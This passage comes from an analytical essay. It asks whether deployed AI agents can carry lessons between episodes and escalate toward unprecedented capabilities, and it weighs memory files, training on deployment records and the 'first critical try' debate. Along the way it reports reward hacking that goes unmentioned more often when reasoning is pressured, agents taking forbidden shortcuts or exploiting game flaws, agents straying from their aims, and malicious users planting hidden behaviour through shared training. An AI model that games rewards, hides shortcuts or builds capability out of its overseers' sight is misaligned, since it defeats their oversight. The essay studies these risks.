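In most of these systems, the model controls little of its own training. Zelikman and colleagues chose STaR's problems and supplied the answers. SPIRAL's model produced its own opponents, but the researchers chose the games, defined a win and stopped training after 400 updates. SEAL's model wrote its own training text, but people chose the passages and the questions used to decide which text earned a reward. The sleep framework consolidated on a fixed schedule. Chen and colleagues decided what counted as a lesson and started each round.

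A deployed agent therefore usually cannot use a failed trial to change its weights, however informative the trial was. It would need access to the weights, computing power for training and a way to score its attempts. The agent that edited its own weights in November 2026 took over part of this work by diagnosing its own failures, but in a research system built for that purpose.

Developers who control the training loop do not fully control what the model learns. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes a small experimental run in which training put pressure on the model's written reasoning. This made signs of reward hacking (scoring well through unintended shortcuts) 26% more common and raised the share of hacks the model did not mention from 11.2% to 36.4%.

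Developers can also train models on records from deployed agents, which would carry lessons into later episodes even if the agents kept no memory.

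## Does stateless deployment block learning between episodes?

Agents can retain lessons between episodes in several ways, including training on deployment records. The most common objection to incremental escalation, that deployed agents have no way to do this, is sound for agents that carry over nothing, but many agents in use in late 2026 carry over quite a lot.

### The strict argument

What an agent does in an episode depends on its weights, its harness, the text in its context at the start, the environment it works in, and chance:

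trajectory = f(weights, harness, starting context, environment, chance)

If the first four are the same at the start of every episode, and the random choices in one episode are independent of those in the others, then nothing on the right-hand side depends on earlier episodes. So the agent's chance of success on the fiftieth episode is the same as on the first, whatever happened in the 49 before it.

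This argument is valid however intelligent the model is. A more intelligent model may learn a great deal within an episode, but it has to learn it all again in the next one. The argument also holds when each episode brings a different user with a different request, provided that the agent's earlier actions don't affect which users and requests come later.

However, the conclusion holds only if nothing carries over between episodes, and even a tiny record can help. Suppose an agent has to open a lock with three dials of ten digits each, and gets one try per episode. A stateless agent that guesses at random needs 1,000 tries on average. With a list of the combinations that have failed, it needs about 500. If the lock also shows which dials are right, an agent with one line of notes needs at most ten tries, because it can keep each correct digit and move the other dials on by one. Without notes,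 this feedback doesn't help, and the average is still 1,000.

### Recurrence and accumulation

A model can repeat a behaviour in many separate episodes without any of its copies having learned it from another. Suppose a model's weights make it take a forbidden shortcut in 2% of its coding sessions from the start. Ten thousand sessions will contain about 200 cases, and someone reading the reports as they arrive could easily mistake them for a spreading habit. GPT-6 Astra's perfect scores at Earthborne Rangers may also have occurred without learning between episodes, since separate copies could each have spotted the overpowered card in the database.

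Timing helps distinguish recurrence from accumulation. If the model version stays the same and a behaviour appears about as often in the first 5,000 sessions as in the last 5,000, it is probably just recurring. A rise from 50 cases to 150 is hard to explain by chance, but users may have started to bring different tasks. A better test is to compare the agent's performance with and without the record of earlier sessions. Erasing an agent's memory can stop accumulation, but it doesn't remove a tendency in the weights.

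### Five links between episodes

Information can pass from one episode or attempt to a later one in at least five ways.

| Link | What it carries | How much | How fast | Who opens it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory files | Notes and summaries | What the harness can fit into a later context | By a later session | The developer who builds the feature and the user who leaves it on |
| One long run | The transcript, then summaries of it | One context plus the summaries | At once | Whoever sets the length of the run |
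| Work left in the environment | Code, tests, documents, logs | As much as the storage holds | When the next agent opens the files | Whoever lets the agent save its work |
| People and other agents | Advice, better prompts, shared instructions | Usually a few pages | Minutes to months | Anyone who sees the results |
| Training on deployment records | Changes to the weights | Patterns from up to millions of sessions | Hours to months | The developer, within users' settings and contracts |

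Even within one long run, an agent can lose a lesson when the harness compacts the context into a summary. Dwarkesh Patel wrote in a 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would often undo an improvement that Patel had worked hard to find with it, because the summary left out the reason for the improvement.

Keeping everything in context instead takes a lot of computer memory. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, from June 2026, puts the memory requirement at 320 kilobytes per token for Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024. It also equates an hour of video with about a million tokens. At those rates, six months of full-time work recorded as video would take roughly a billion tokens and 320 terabytes of memory. Text is far more compact than video, and newer designs compress the stored context, but memory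 use still grows with every hour of work kept in context.

Work left in the environment can carry lessons between episodes, but it is easy to overlook because no setting labels it as memory. When a coding agent fixes a bug and adds a test for it, a later agent that reintroduces the bug will see the test fail. If the first agent rewrites a function that it had misread, later agents are less likely to misread it. Preventing this carryover would require giving each episode a fresh copy of the files, which would defeat the purpose of most coding work. However, some of what carries over is unfinished work rather than a lesson.

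The files can include the agent's own harness. SICA is a research agent that edits its own code in response to benchmark results. It raised its score on SWE-Bench, a collection of real software bugs, from 17% to 53%. The strict argument doesn't apply to such an agent, because its harness changes between attempts.

People can also pass lessons between episodes. If a user sees an agent fail, adds a sentence to the instructions and starts a new session, the user has passed information between two episodes that share no memory. A developer can do the same for thousands of agents at once by updating their shared instructions. This process is slow and conveys little information, but a person can judge which lessons are worth passing on, which agents often do badly. Other agents can also pass on lessons, as in Epoch AI's multi-agent harness.

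Training on deployment records can draw on the most experience, but it usually takes the longest because what the model learns isn't available until the next release. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has shortened that wait by updating its Composer model from users' sessions as often as every five hours. Cursor's Tab model, which predicts a programmer's next edit, learns from more than 400 million requests a day. But as the Dwarkesh Podcast points out, Tab learns the same thing from all of them, namely which edits users accept.

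Training also keeps much less detail than context does. Patel estimates that Llama 3 70B retained about 0.075 bits per token of its training text, roughly 35 million times less than it stores per token in context. Patel considers this compression useful, because people get better at a job by absorbing a few insights rather than memorising a transcript of every day.

### What ChatGPT and coding agents carry over

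ChatGPT began as a stateless product and has steadily gained memory. The Decoder dates its original memory feature to April 2024. The feature saved only what a user clearly asked it to save, such as a trip to Singapore in July. OpenAI compares using it to talking with someone who took a few notes but forgot everything else, and says the notes tended to go out of date. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced "dreaming", a background process that reads past chats and curates memories automatically.

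OpenAI began releasing a new version to paying users in the United States in June 2026 and planned to extend it to free users within weeks, having cut the required computing by a factor of five. Despite the similar name, OpenAI's process writes notes about the user, whereas the "dreaming" stage in Google's sleep framework changes the model's weights.

OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes two settings that let users control ChatGPT's memory, one for details they have asked it to remember and one for information from their past chats. Deleting a chat may leave a separate saved memory in place, so OpenAI advises users who want to remove a particular memory to look for it in the memory summary, saved memories, regular and archived chats, stored files and connected apps.

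A temporary chat comes much closer to strictly stateless deployment. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, these chats don't use memory or contribute to training. The user can still copy an answer into the next conversation.

These features show that sessions are no longer isolated, but they are weak evidence of growing skill. Much of what ChatGPT stores concerns one person's work, travel and tastes. A stored preference for Thai food can help it suggest lunch, but doesn't make it better at planning.

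The notes that coding agents keep are closer to strategy. Claude Code reads instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md, and Cursor lets users write rules for its agents. A person or an agent can record in such a file that a test fails unless another program is running, or that a tempting approach has already failed twice. Other users' agents don't receive these lessons by default, so many companies may each have to discover the same thing.

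### Who allows training on sessions?

A developer could pool those discoveries by training on everyone's sessions, but it needs permission. OpenAI may train on a user's chats and saved memories if the user has the "Improve the model for everyone" setting turned on. By default, it does not train on content from its Team, Enterprise and Education customers. Anthropic keeps business customers' traffic on Claude Fable 5 and its other most capable models for 30 days to detect misuse, and has said it won't train new Claude models on this data.

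Business customers therefore withhold much of the experience that would teach a model how companies work. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (Dwarkesh Podcast, August 2026), Patel expects developers to try to change this, perhaps by subsidising customers who allow training on their sessions or by keeping their best models from those who refuse. Customers would have a reason to resist, because a model that has spent months learning how a company works would be hard to replace with a rival developer's.

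### A separate model for each customer

An alternative is to train a separate version of the model for each customer, so that what it learns from one company never reaches another. Engram, founded by Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, is working on this. Lin also introduced sparse memory fine-tuning to reduce forgetting. Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* describes the aim as putting a team's knowledge into the weights, so that the model knows the company as well as someone who has worked there for several years.

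One obstacle is that a single user's sessions provide little data. They may contain plenty for a person to learn from, but weight updates usually need many more examples than learning from context does.

Giving each user a separate copy of the weights would also be expensive. To generate text, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory at every step, and thousands of conversations can share one reading if they use the same weights. The Dwarkesh Podcast estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 needs more than 2,400 simultaneous conversations to make full use of its hardware. One person with a private copy of all the weights might get less than a hundredth of that efficiency, though a large company could keep its own copy busy. The cost would be much lower if the lessons fit into a small set of extra weights attached to a shared model, but nobody knows how much of a job could be learned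 that way.

### Does an agent need to learn on the job?

Patel argued in a 2025 essay that large companies were kept from using language models more widely less by timid management than by the models' inability to learn between sessions. After spending over a hundred hours building tools for a podcast, Patel rated the models 5 out of 10 at tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. Within a session, a model's suggestions became useful after Patel had rewritten a few of its paragraphs, but by the next session it had lost what it had picked up about style.

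Patel compared the situation to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next one written notes about what went wrong. No student would play well on the first try, however good the notes became. In the essay, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. Transformer reported that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed that the problem was serious.

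Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI commentator, replied in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that Patel could fix much of this with better prompts. If a few rewritten paragraphs taught the model Patel's style, Patel could put a collection of such examples into the context at the start of every session.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment on the essay that reinforcement learning need not be fundamentally different from human learning. He argued that people at work mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust. He said models were worse at judging their own work and needed more examples, but that both weaknesses were shrinking. He also thought that something other than learning on the job limited models on most useful tasks.

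In June 2026 Patel argued that whatever a model learns in context is lost unless it reaches the weights. Patel was responding to the strongest version of the case for context, which holds that if new employees need six months to become productive, a model with a large enough context could hold those six months of experience. Patel added that training before release couldn't replace this experience, because nobody can rerun an election or the founding of a company thousands of times to find out which decisions mattered. Patel also doubted that an agent could accumulate new skills by passing notes to itself.

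The autumn results in Earthborne Rangers, where three models improved by using notes while their weights stayed fixed, count against this last claim as a general rule. The saxophone comparison is also unfair to models in one respect, because each new student is a beginner with untrained fingers, while each new copy of a model is already competent and may lack only the right plan. But written advice suits a card game unusually well, and Patel is concerned with whole jobs, which the game doesn't test.

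By November, Patel had changed the forecast but kept the diagnosis. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel's reasons included AI's rapid progress in mathematics and its growing role in AI research. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

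Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still held that missing learning abilities make models less productive. Patel observed that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but couldn't be a video editor. But Patel had changed position on how much this matters to progress, and now thinks AI can become very good at AI research without first learning on the job as people do, because research offers so many measurable results to train on. Automated research would then make AI more capable in general. To track this, Patel suggests measuring, among other things, how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen, which is close to what Epoch AI tests with Earthborne Rangers.

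Developers have a strong commercial reason to let agents learn from one episode to the next, whether or not Patel is right about notes. Their agents collectively gain experience of research and office work much faster than any person could, and most of it is wasted. Patel estimates that serving users takes 30% to 50% of a leading developer's computing power and does almost nothing to improve the model. Developers can start adding memory without a breakthrough, since a text file can already keep an agent from repeating an error, but updating the weights without causing forgetting is harder. Useful agents are therefore unlikely to remain stateless, though they may not learn as well as people.

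### What this does to tests before release

Ou and Burnham point out that if an AI system can learn unfamiliar tasks through experience, its dangerous capabilities become harder to determine before release. A test of fresh copies measures an agent's initial ability. If the agent then improves through its notes, a result that was accurate when the test was run can be too low six months later. Developers could repeat the test on agents with long histories, but each user's agent has a different history, so a small sample might miss the agents that had learned the most.

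Weight updates would also make models harder to evaluate and secure. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference talk, observes that many methods of evaluating and aligning models assume a single base model that doesn't change. In *8 Predictions*, Patel argues that checks at release would make little sense for a model that updates every day on millions of sessions. If lessons from different users update the same weights, a malicious user could also try to plant a hidden behaviour in everyone's model.

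Patel suggests that governments inspect developers every month or quarter instead, and concludes that locking in safety regulation now would be a mistake. The suggestion is persuasive, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it, because a law could require these repeated inspections. Memory files would also be easier to inspect than weight changes, because an inspector can read a file and delete a dangerous instruction from it, but has no comparable way to read what a model has learned from a change in its weights.

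## Could small trials add up to an unprecedented capability?

Many deployed agents can now keep lessons from one episode to the next, so a lack of memory no longer rules out incremental escalation. But even an agent with perfect notes makes no progress if its trials reveal little, if one failure ends the project, if lessons from small cases are wrong for large ones, or if its goal changes between trials.

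### A five-stage example

In an invented example, an agent gets one try at each of a project's five stages and has a 30% chance of completing the first. If it learns nothing along the way, its chance stays at 30% for each later stage, and it completes all five with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. Dividing the project into stages then gives the agent no better odds than a single attempt with a 0.24% chance of success.

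Now suppose each completed stage teaches the agent something about the next one, and so closes a fixed share of the gap between its current chance and certainty:

next chance = current chance + share × (1 − current chance)

If the share is a quarter, the five chances are 0.30, 0.48, 0.61, 0.70 and 0.78, and multiplying them gives the project a 4.7% chance of success. If the share is an eighth, the last chance is 0.59 and the project's chance of success is 1.7%. Learning makes success about 20 times as likely in the first case and 7 times in the second. But the project still nearly always fails, largely because the agent has to get through the early stages before it has learned much.

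The agent is much more likely to complete all five stages if it can survive a failure and try the same stage again. The table gives the chance of completing all five, assuming the agent learns only from its successes.

| Share of the gap closed after each stage | One try per stage | Two tries | Three tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24% | 3.5% | 12% |
| An eighth | 1.7% | 15% | 36% |
| A quarter | 4.7% | 27% | 51% |

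An agent that never learns but gets three tries does better than a good learner with one. If retries are unlimited and the agent can resume where it failed, it will eventually finish even without learning, after about 17 tries on average. Learning that closes a quarter of the gap each time cuts the average to about 10, so when failures carry no penalty, learning only saves time.

An eighth is closer than a quarter to what agents have achieved. Averaged over the five stages, an eighth gives a normalized gain of 22% and a quarter gives 39%, compared with 25% for the best system on Continual Learning Bench. Even an eighth may be too high, because the benchmark's designers chose problems with a shared regularity to discover, and an unprecedented project might not have one. The project's later stages would probably also be harder than the first.

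### How much does one trial reveal?

Suppose an agent has a plan that works 30% of the time and thinks of another that works 50% of the time. If it tries each plan once and keeps the one that did better, choosing at random if they tie, it will pick the better plan only 60% of the time. A standard statistical test would need about 90 trials of each plan to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

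Feedback that explains a failure, such as the judge's breakdown in EdgeBench's gravitational-wave task, is much more useful than a bare pass or fail. Software tests and simulators often provide this kind of detail, but a business strategy may take months to produce a result, and that result could have several causes.

An apparent success can also be false, and Stroebl and colleagues found that this happens more often on harder tasks. An agent that mistakes a failure for a success will carry the wrong lesson into the next stage, where the mistake may be much harder to trace.

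### Which failures can an agent afford?

A failed attempt in a simulator uses little more than computing time. Elsewhere, it may use up money, materials or other people's patience. In *AGI Ruin*, an essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) argues that no AI could learn to build nanotechnology by failing at it a million times, because the attempts would be too expensive. He also argues that an AI would not get a thousand tries at a drastic act such as destroying the world's AI chips, because people would notice the failures.

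A project can also be a single attempt even if its parts can be retried. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, Yudkowsky gives the example of a shoe start-up whose founders can try one design after another but get only one company before the money runs out.

Suppose the five-stage project has a limit like this, and the agent gets ten tries in total to divide among the stages as needed. Without learning, it finishes 15% of the time. If it closes a quarter of the gap after each stage, it finishes 66% of the time. Learning helps a lot when tries are limited, because every failure the agent avoids early on leaves another try for later.

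It can be hard to tell in advance which failures are survivable. Yudkowsky describes the end of Viking 1, a NASA lander that had worked on Mars for six years. Its engineers had planned for trouble by making its software updatable by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect the ageing battery, which accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive a correction, so the engineers could not fix what would otherwise have been an ordinary bug.

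### Does the aim persist?

Small trials can add up to a capability only if they share an aim. Deployed agents usually take their aims from their instructions, and if one user wants a spreadsheet repaired and the next wants a holiday planned, a thousand such episodes do not build toward any particular capability.

The condition is easy to meet when a person or an organisation supplies the aim, for example by giving an agent the same research problem every morning, because the agent then needs no lasting goal of its own. A goal in a memory file can also meet the condition, provided that the agent acts on it in later episodes. Agents don't always keep to their aims. Two agents in FutureSim, for example, skipped ahead.

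Persistence is more doubtful if the aim has to come from the models themselves and last through several releases. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2025), in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, thinks a model is unlikely to care only about a goal that a much later model could achieve, and to act for that successor's benefit. One commenter asked whether Barak would think differently if the models were perfectly allied. Such models might keep a common aim, but whether models would be allied across releases is itself in doubt.

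Similar aims in separate agents would not be enough for escalation either. *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) considers a scenario where many AI systems seek power without coordinating and together leave people powerless. This could happen even if no system learned from another. It would be a serious problem, but one of recurrence rather than growing skill.

### Do lessons hold for harder cases?

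Escalation depends most heavily on transfer from easier tasks to harder ones. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured this with seven models of 1 to 14 billion weights. They first rated every question in six benchmarks by how thousands of other models had done on it, using a formula from educational testing:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

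A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and a model whose ability is two units above the difficulty has an 88% chance. Kordi and colleagues sorted the questions in each benchmark into ten groups, from easiest to hardest, and fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each group.

Training helped most on the groups of questions closest in difficulty to the group the model had trained on. The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and sometimes the model did worse than before training. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, a model trained on the easiest questions did well on slightly harder ones, but its results got worse quickly from the sixth group upwards.

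This is evidence against large jumps in difficulty, but an agent could still progress in small steps by practising on the first group, then the second, then the third. Kordi and colleagues trained each copy on only one group, so they leave open whether training on the groups in order of difficulty would work.

They also found that people are poor judges of what is hard for a model. For instance, school grade and the number of reasoning steps mostly had little relation to the models' results. A plan that looks gradual to its designer could therefore contain a step that is far too hard for the agent, and a step that looks hard could be easy.

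The training method may also matter. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports an experiment where Qwen models trained on 802 easier problems and then attempted harder ones. Every method except plain fine-tuning, which Kordi and colleagues used, improved results on the harder problems, and reinforcement learning did best. Scores still fell as the problems became more complex, and the models were even worse at applying a procedure when it appeared in a different form.

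Both experiments changed the models' weights. Hu and colleagues' memory experiment is more relevant to an agent that relies on notes. In that experiment, full records of easier tasks hindered the agent on harder ones, but short lessons did not. An agent may be able to progress from easy tasks to harder ones, but only if it keeps the right kind of record and each increase in difficulty is small for that agent.

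### When the larger version behaves differently

A long run of successes can mislead if something new becomes important at a larger size. A 2006 article from the American Institute of Steel Construction recounts Galileo's stories of large ships and obelisks that broke apart even though their builders had carefully scaled them up from smaller ones that held.

If a builder doubles every dimension of a beam, it becomes eight times as heavy, but its cross-section is only four times as large, so its own weight strains the material twice as much. The small beam shows no sign of this problem because its weight hardly matters at that size.

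Railway engineers later had a similar experience with the Dee Bridge in England, which collapsed in 1847. Its designer, Robert Stephenson, had built many shorter bridges of the same type, according to the engineer Henry Petroski. Civil Engineering Magazine's *Success Syndrome* adds that such bridges had performed well for a decade and a half, and attributes the collapse to a hidden weakness that became decisive at the larger size. There had been a warning on the Dee Bridge itself, where a painter had measured one girder bending by five and a half inches.

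The Dee Bridge was one of several such failures. Petroski, in *American Scientist* (2004), describes Paul Sibly's study of four types of large metal bridge whose designers had extended existing methods to new situations. The collapses came about 30 years apart. Sibly and A. C. Walker, quoted in Engineers Ireland's *The 30 year failure cycle*, explained that the engineers had made the bridges as strong as accepted methods required, but with the "unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour". The Tacoma Narrows bridge, for instance, moved dangerously in the wind.

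An agent that kept notes on the earlier bridges would have recorded many successes and recommended the same design again. But engineers selected all of these cases because something went wrong, and far more long bridges have stood than fallen. The cases show that success at a small scale can mislead, but not how often it does.

### The dispute over the first critical try

A long dispute in AI safety also concerns whether small trials prepare anyone for a decisive step. There the learners are the developers, who have to learn how to make AI safe. Yudkowsky argues that they must succeed on the "first critical try", the first time they run an AI powerful enough that a failure would kill everyone. They can experiment on weaker systems beforehand, but their methods then have to work in conditions that nobody could test safely.

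In the 2026 essay, Yudkowsky compares this with Mars Observer, an $813 million probe that NASA lost in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. NASA had flown earlier probes, could test equipment in vacuum chambers and understood the physics very well. The most likely cause was that fuel vapours leaked slowly through a valve during 11 months of weightlessness and exploded when the engine restarted. Tests on Earth could not fully reproduce those conditions.

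In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2022) accepts that developers have to get the critical try right. But he says Yudkowsky often conflates this with the claim that nobody can learn anything useful from experiments before then. Christiano expects researchers to learn a great deal from trial and error. He also doubts that they will face a drastic jump in intelligence, because they can keep training AI systems as the systems' abilities gradually increase.

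In his later essay, Yudkowsky makes clear that earlier experience helps, but he is concerned about whether developers will learn enough from it. The French learned from the First World War and built the Maginot Line, a chain of border forts that would have served them well in that war. In 1940 the German army came through the Ardennes forest instead, and France fell before it could apply this new lesson.

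Carlsmith more clearly separates needing to succeed on the first try from being likely to fail. Taking a sip from a new bottle of water is a critical try, because the water might contain poison, but nobody worries about it. Needing to be right the first time is only alarming if there is a serious chance of being wrong. Carlsmith also points out that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in similar situations where less is at stake. Two months before Apollo 11 landed, the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lander to within about 15 kilometres of the Moon's surface.

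Barak expects AI to advance through many models of slowly growing ability, so that developers would always be applying what they learned from earlier problems to the next one. A commenter objected that gradual progress does not remove the gap between failures that people can learn from and failures that kill them. Clara Collier, who reviewed Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, wrote in a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that the real disagreement is over whether gradual progress gives people more than one chance.

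Gradual progress probably gives people more chances to learn, but it may not give them another chance at the decisive step. The safety researcher Sam Marks, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, calls the disagreement quantitative. Marks thinks the risk at each level of AI ability depends substantially on preparation with weaker systems, including how much time developers have with those systems and how closely the systems resemble stronger ones.

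The five-stage example illustrates how much depends on that resemblance. Suppose the agent gets three tries at each of the first four stages but only one at the last, and closes a quarter of the gap after each stage. If its lessons apply fully to the last stage, it completes the project 40% of the time. If the last stage is so different that its chance there drops back to 0.3, the figure is 15%. If habits from the earlier stages lower that chance to 0.1, the figure is 5%, slightly worse than for an agent that had learned nothing at any stage. The agent's record after four stages would look the same in all three cases.

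An agent preparing for something unprecedented would have the same reason to doubt its rehearsals as developers have to doubt their tests. A commenter on *Irretrievability* points out that the attacker and the defender in a war each get only one try, and that one of them often succeeds. Germany could not rehearse invading France, nor could France rehearse defending itself.

### Reaching a new capability without rehearsing it

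An agent may be able to reach an unprecedented capability in small steps. Christiano expects the first transformative AI systems to learn smaller tasks with quick feedback, then combine those abilities in large projects, at first alongside many people. Institutions usually achieve new things this way. Before the first moon landing, separate teams tested the engines, suits and computers, though nobody rehearsed the whole landing. This approach works well when the parts behave together as they did separately, but it is much less dependable when the danger comes from the combination, as when a bridge is strong enough but moves in the wind.

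Reasoning can also replace some of the trials. Engineers can use the calculation about the beam to predict the trouble with a large one before anyone builds it, and the GPT-6 Astra agent in MazeBench worked out its route through a new ice maze in advance. But such predictions depend on prior knowledge, and that agent had already learned how ice behaves. Even good knowledge doesn't guarantee success, since NASA's engineers were reasoning from excellent physics when they lost Mars Observer.

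Finally, a model may acquire the skill in training and need no trials in deployment. Yudkowsky cites AlphaZero, which surpassed human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. It failed many times during that training, but the failures had almost no consequences. Yudkowsky also expects abilities to spread beyond the tasks developers intended, since a system that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones. On this view, an unprecedented capability would come from training that generalises well, and the deployed agent might use it successfully on its first attempt.

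This reply weakens the argument for escalation in deployment, because it makes a series of small trials unnecessary, but it does not make new capabilities less likely. Barak thinks people would still see misaligned behaviour in a series of growing failures long before a catastrophe, since developers release each generation of models into real use. That is plausible for tendencies that appear in ordinary work, but less certain for a specific skill, which can appear as suddenly as Astra's perfect scores in Earthborne Rangers.
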